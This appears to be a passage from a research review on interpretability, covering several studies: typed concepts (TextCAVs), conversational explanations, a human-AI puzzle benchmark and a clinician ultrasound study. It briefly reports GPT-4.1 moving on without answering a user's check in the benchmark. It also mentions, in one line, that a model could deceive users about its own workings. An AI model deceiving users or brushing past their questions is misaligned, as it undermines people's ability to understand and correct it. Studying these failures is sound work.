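*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) describes TextCAVs, a method that lets users define a concept by typing a word or a sentence. The image-and-text model CLIP turns the text into a vector, and a trained linear map translates this vector into the activations of the model under test. Nicolson entered the method in a competition to find cues that the organisers had planted in an image classifier. Online workers who saw a fixed list of five concepts picked the right cue from eight options in 29% of cases on average, compared with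 12.5% for guessing. In a second challenge, the researchers could try more words whenever a result looked odd, and they found all four secret cues: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

This is encouraging for interactive use, but the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers knew their own method well and the secret cues were all everyday objects, which TextCAVs found more easily than other kinds of cue. Typing a word also doesn't guarantee that the user and the model mean the same thing by it. The vector for "hair" represents whatever CLIP associates with the word, which could include scalps, so typed concepts need the sorting procedure too.

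### Explanations that answer questions

Users can also clear up misunderstandings by asking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained an image-and-text model called EMCEE to answer questions about four common methods that show which parts of an image mattered. They divided 60 people with no research background in explanations into three equal groups. One group talked to EMCEE, one talked to LLaVA-1.5, the model EMCEE was built from, and one spent 15 minutes reading the explanation alone. Before and after, participants tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers by looking at explanations of their outputs. These are the averages over the four methods:

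| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Change in trust (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.3 |
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | 0.0 |

Conversation helped more than extra reading time. Participants asked 358 questions across the 40 conversations, and 168 of them were about the explanation on the screen.

It is less clear what participants learned. The researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifier had the more reasonable explanation, so participants could succeed by picking the explanation that looked most sensible. This tests how well people read explanations, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would easily mislead a user with this habit. Annotators also rated about one in six of a sample of EMCEE's answers as factually wrong. The conversation also depends on the user noticing that something is unclear,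 and a doctor who is sure what "hair" means has no reason to ask.

### Explaining what the user is least likely to share

A system could instead look for the likely misunderstanding itself. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) argue that non-experts mostly ask for explanations when a system surprises them. The helpful explanation then gives the fact or rule that the system used and the user doesn't share, which they call the uncommon ground.

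In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio based on several facts and rules, including that the cake must stay cool, that it is too big for the fridge, and that the patio is cold today. The robot records which of these the user has stated, seen or accepted before, and explains its choice with the one that has the least support in that record. It would tell a user who knows about the fridge but not the weather that the patio is cold. Another user might need to hear about the size of the cake.

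The sorting results could serve as this record for a concept ranking. The system would point out that "hair" includes bald scalps and skip "asymmetry", which the doctor had sorted as the model does. This should supplement the ranking, not replace it, because the most surprising concept may have little influence on the output. Spillner and colleagues note that medical and legal uses may require explanations that are complete or the same for every user. They propose their model for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, and they haven't tested it with users. They also use "common ground" in a weaker sense than we do here, since the two sides can share a fact without knowing that they share it.

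### A benchmark for common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measures grounding with a puzzle. A "Helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes it by text message to a "Worker", who must find the pieces among 24 similar ones and arrange them. The same pieces recur across four puzzles, so the pair can develop short names for them. In half the pairs, the Helper can see the Worker's progress.

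The benchmark records how many puzzles the pair solves, how many words they need, whether they settle on shared names, and how often they ask for clarification, correct a misunderstanding or accept a message. In the first study, 40 people each worked with the language model GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker.

Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but they didn't get better with practice. Earlier studies had found that human pairs who can't see each other's work make up for it by talking more. But without the shared view, these pairs asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections, and most of their messages simply accepted what the other had written. GPT-4.1 sometimes moved on to the next piece when a person asked whether the last one was right. One person told it to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the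 next puzzle.

Some of these results may no longer hold, since GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, and the researchers limit their conclusions to it. There were also only ten people for each combination of role and view. But pairs can exchange many acceptances and still get the puzzle wrong, and a user who answers "ok" to each concept in a list has given equally little evidence of a shared meaning. Showing the mismatches from the sorting procedure gives the user and analyst something like the shared view, because both can see where an interpretation has failed.

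### Can a model share ground at all?

One view is that grounding needs a partner who keeps track of what the other person understands. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it over several turns of conversation, by learning what they know and where they are confused. Without this knowledge, they argue, an explainer has to guess what the user needs and relies on luck or very long explanations. On this view, an image classifier with a ranked list can't establish common ground with anyone, because neither contains any information about the user.

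Poelitz and colleagues provide some support for the opposing view, that reliable coordination on cases is enough. They doubt that mutual knowledge and beliefs between people and language models make sense as a goal, because a model can repeat its partner's words without any deeper understanding. In their benchmark, they therefore use successful joint action as evidence. By the same standard, if a dermatologist and a feature classify several hundred varied pictures in the same way, it makes no practical difference whether the classifier has any beliefs about the dermatologist.

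The two views differ less on testing. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can measure these mental pictures directly. One test they propose has people predict a machine's concept on new examples, which is close to the sorting procedure and resembles forward simulation.

Coordination on cases seems the better standard for validating a ranking, provided that somebody searches for cases that the user and model might classify differently. The perfect agreement on the first 20 pictures of hair was misleading because nobody had yet thought of bald scalps. A partner that understood the user well might have thought of them sooner, but in the sorting procedure the analyst can look for such cases. The procedure also doesn't need the model's cooperation, because it uses activations rather than the model's account of itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that their approach may be the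 wrong tool for a model that deceives its users.

### When explanations don't match how users decide

A user may understand an explanation and still find that it has little to do with how they would decide. Nicolson studied this with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of training images of known age.

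| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | – | 70% | 73% |

The clinicians reported less trust in the model once they saw its explanations, although they followed it slightly more. The thesis's abstract states that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match the users' own decision making. The results only partly support this. Average error fell a little further with explanations, though not significantly. Error rose for four of the ten clinicians, by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. All ten went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have affected results in the last stage.

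Nicolson hypothesises that trust fell because the explanations didn't match the clinicians' reasoning, which fits some of the clinicians' comments. One couldn't understand why explanations referred to fetuses of a completely different age, and another remarked that the model was analysing an area that nobody can assess with the naked eye. But the study didn't compare explanations that matched the clinicians' reasoning with others that didn't, so something else, such as confusing heatmaps, may have put them off.

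Nicolson recommends developing explanations that better match clinicians' reasoning. This could mean clearer pictures, better training, or a new model that uses the structures clinicians look at. But keeping the same model and replacing its real evidence with something familiar in the explanation would mislead clinicians. For example, if a model relies on a texture that sonographers can't see, an explanation that points to the shape of the skull would probably restore their trust, but it would be false. Their lower trust may be justified if the original explanation revealed a real weakness in the model.

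To test whether a new explanation helps users understand the model better, the analyst can repeat the sorting task and run a forward simulation with two groups of users, one shown the old explanation and one shown the new. If the new explanation raises trust but users predict the model's output no better, it probably appeals to them without improving their understanding.
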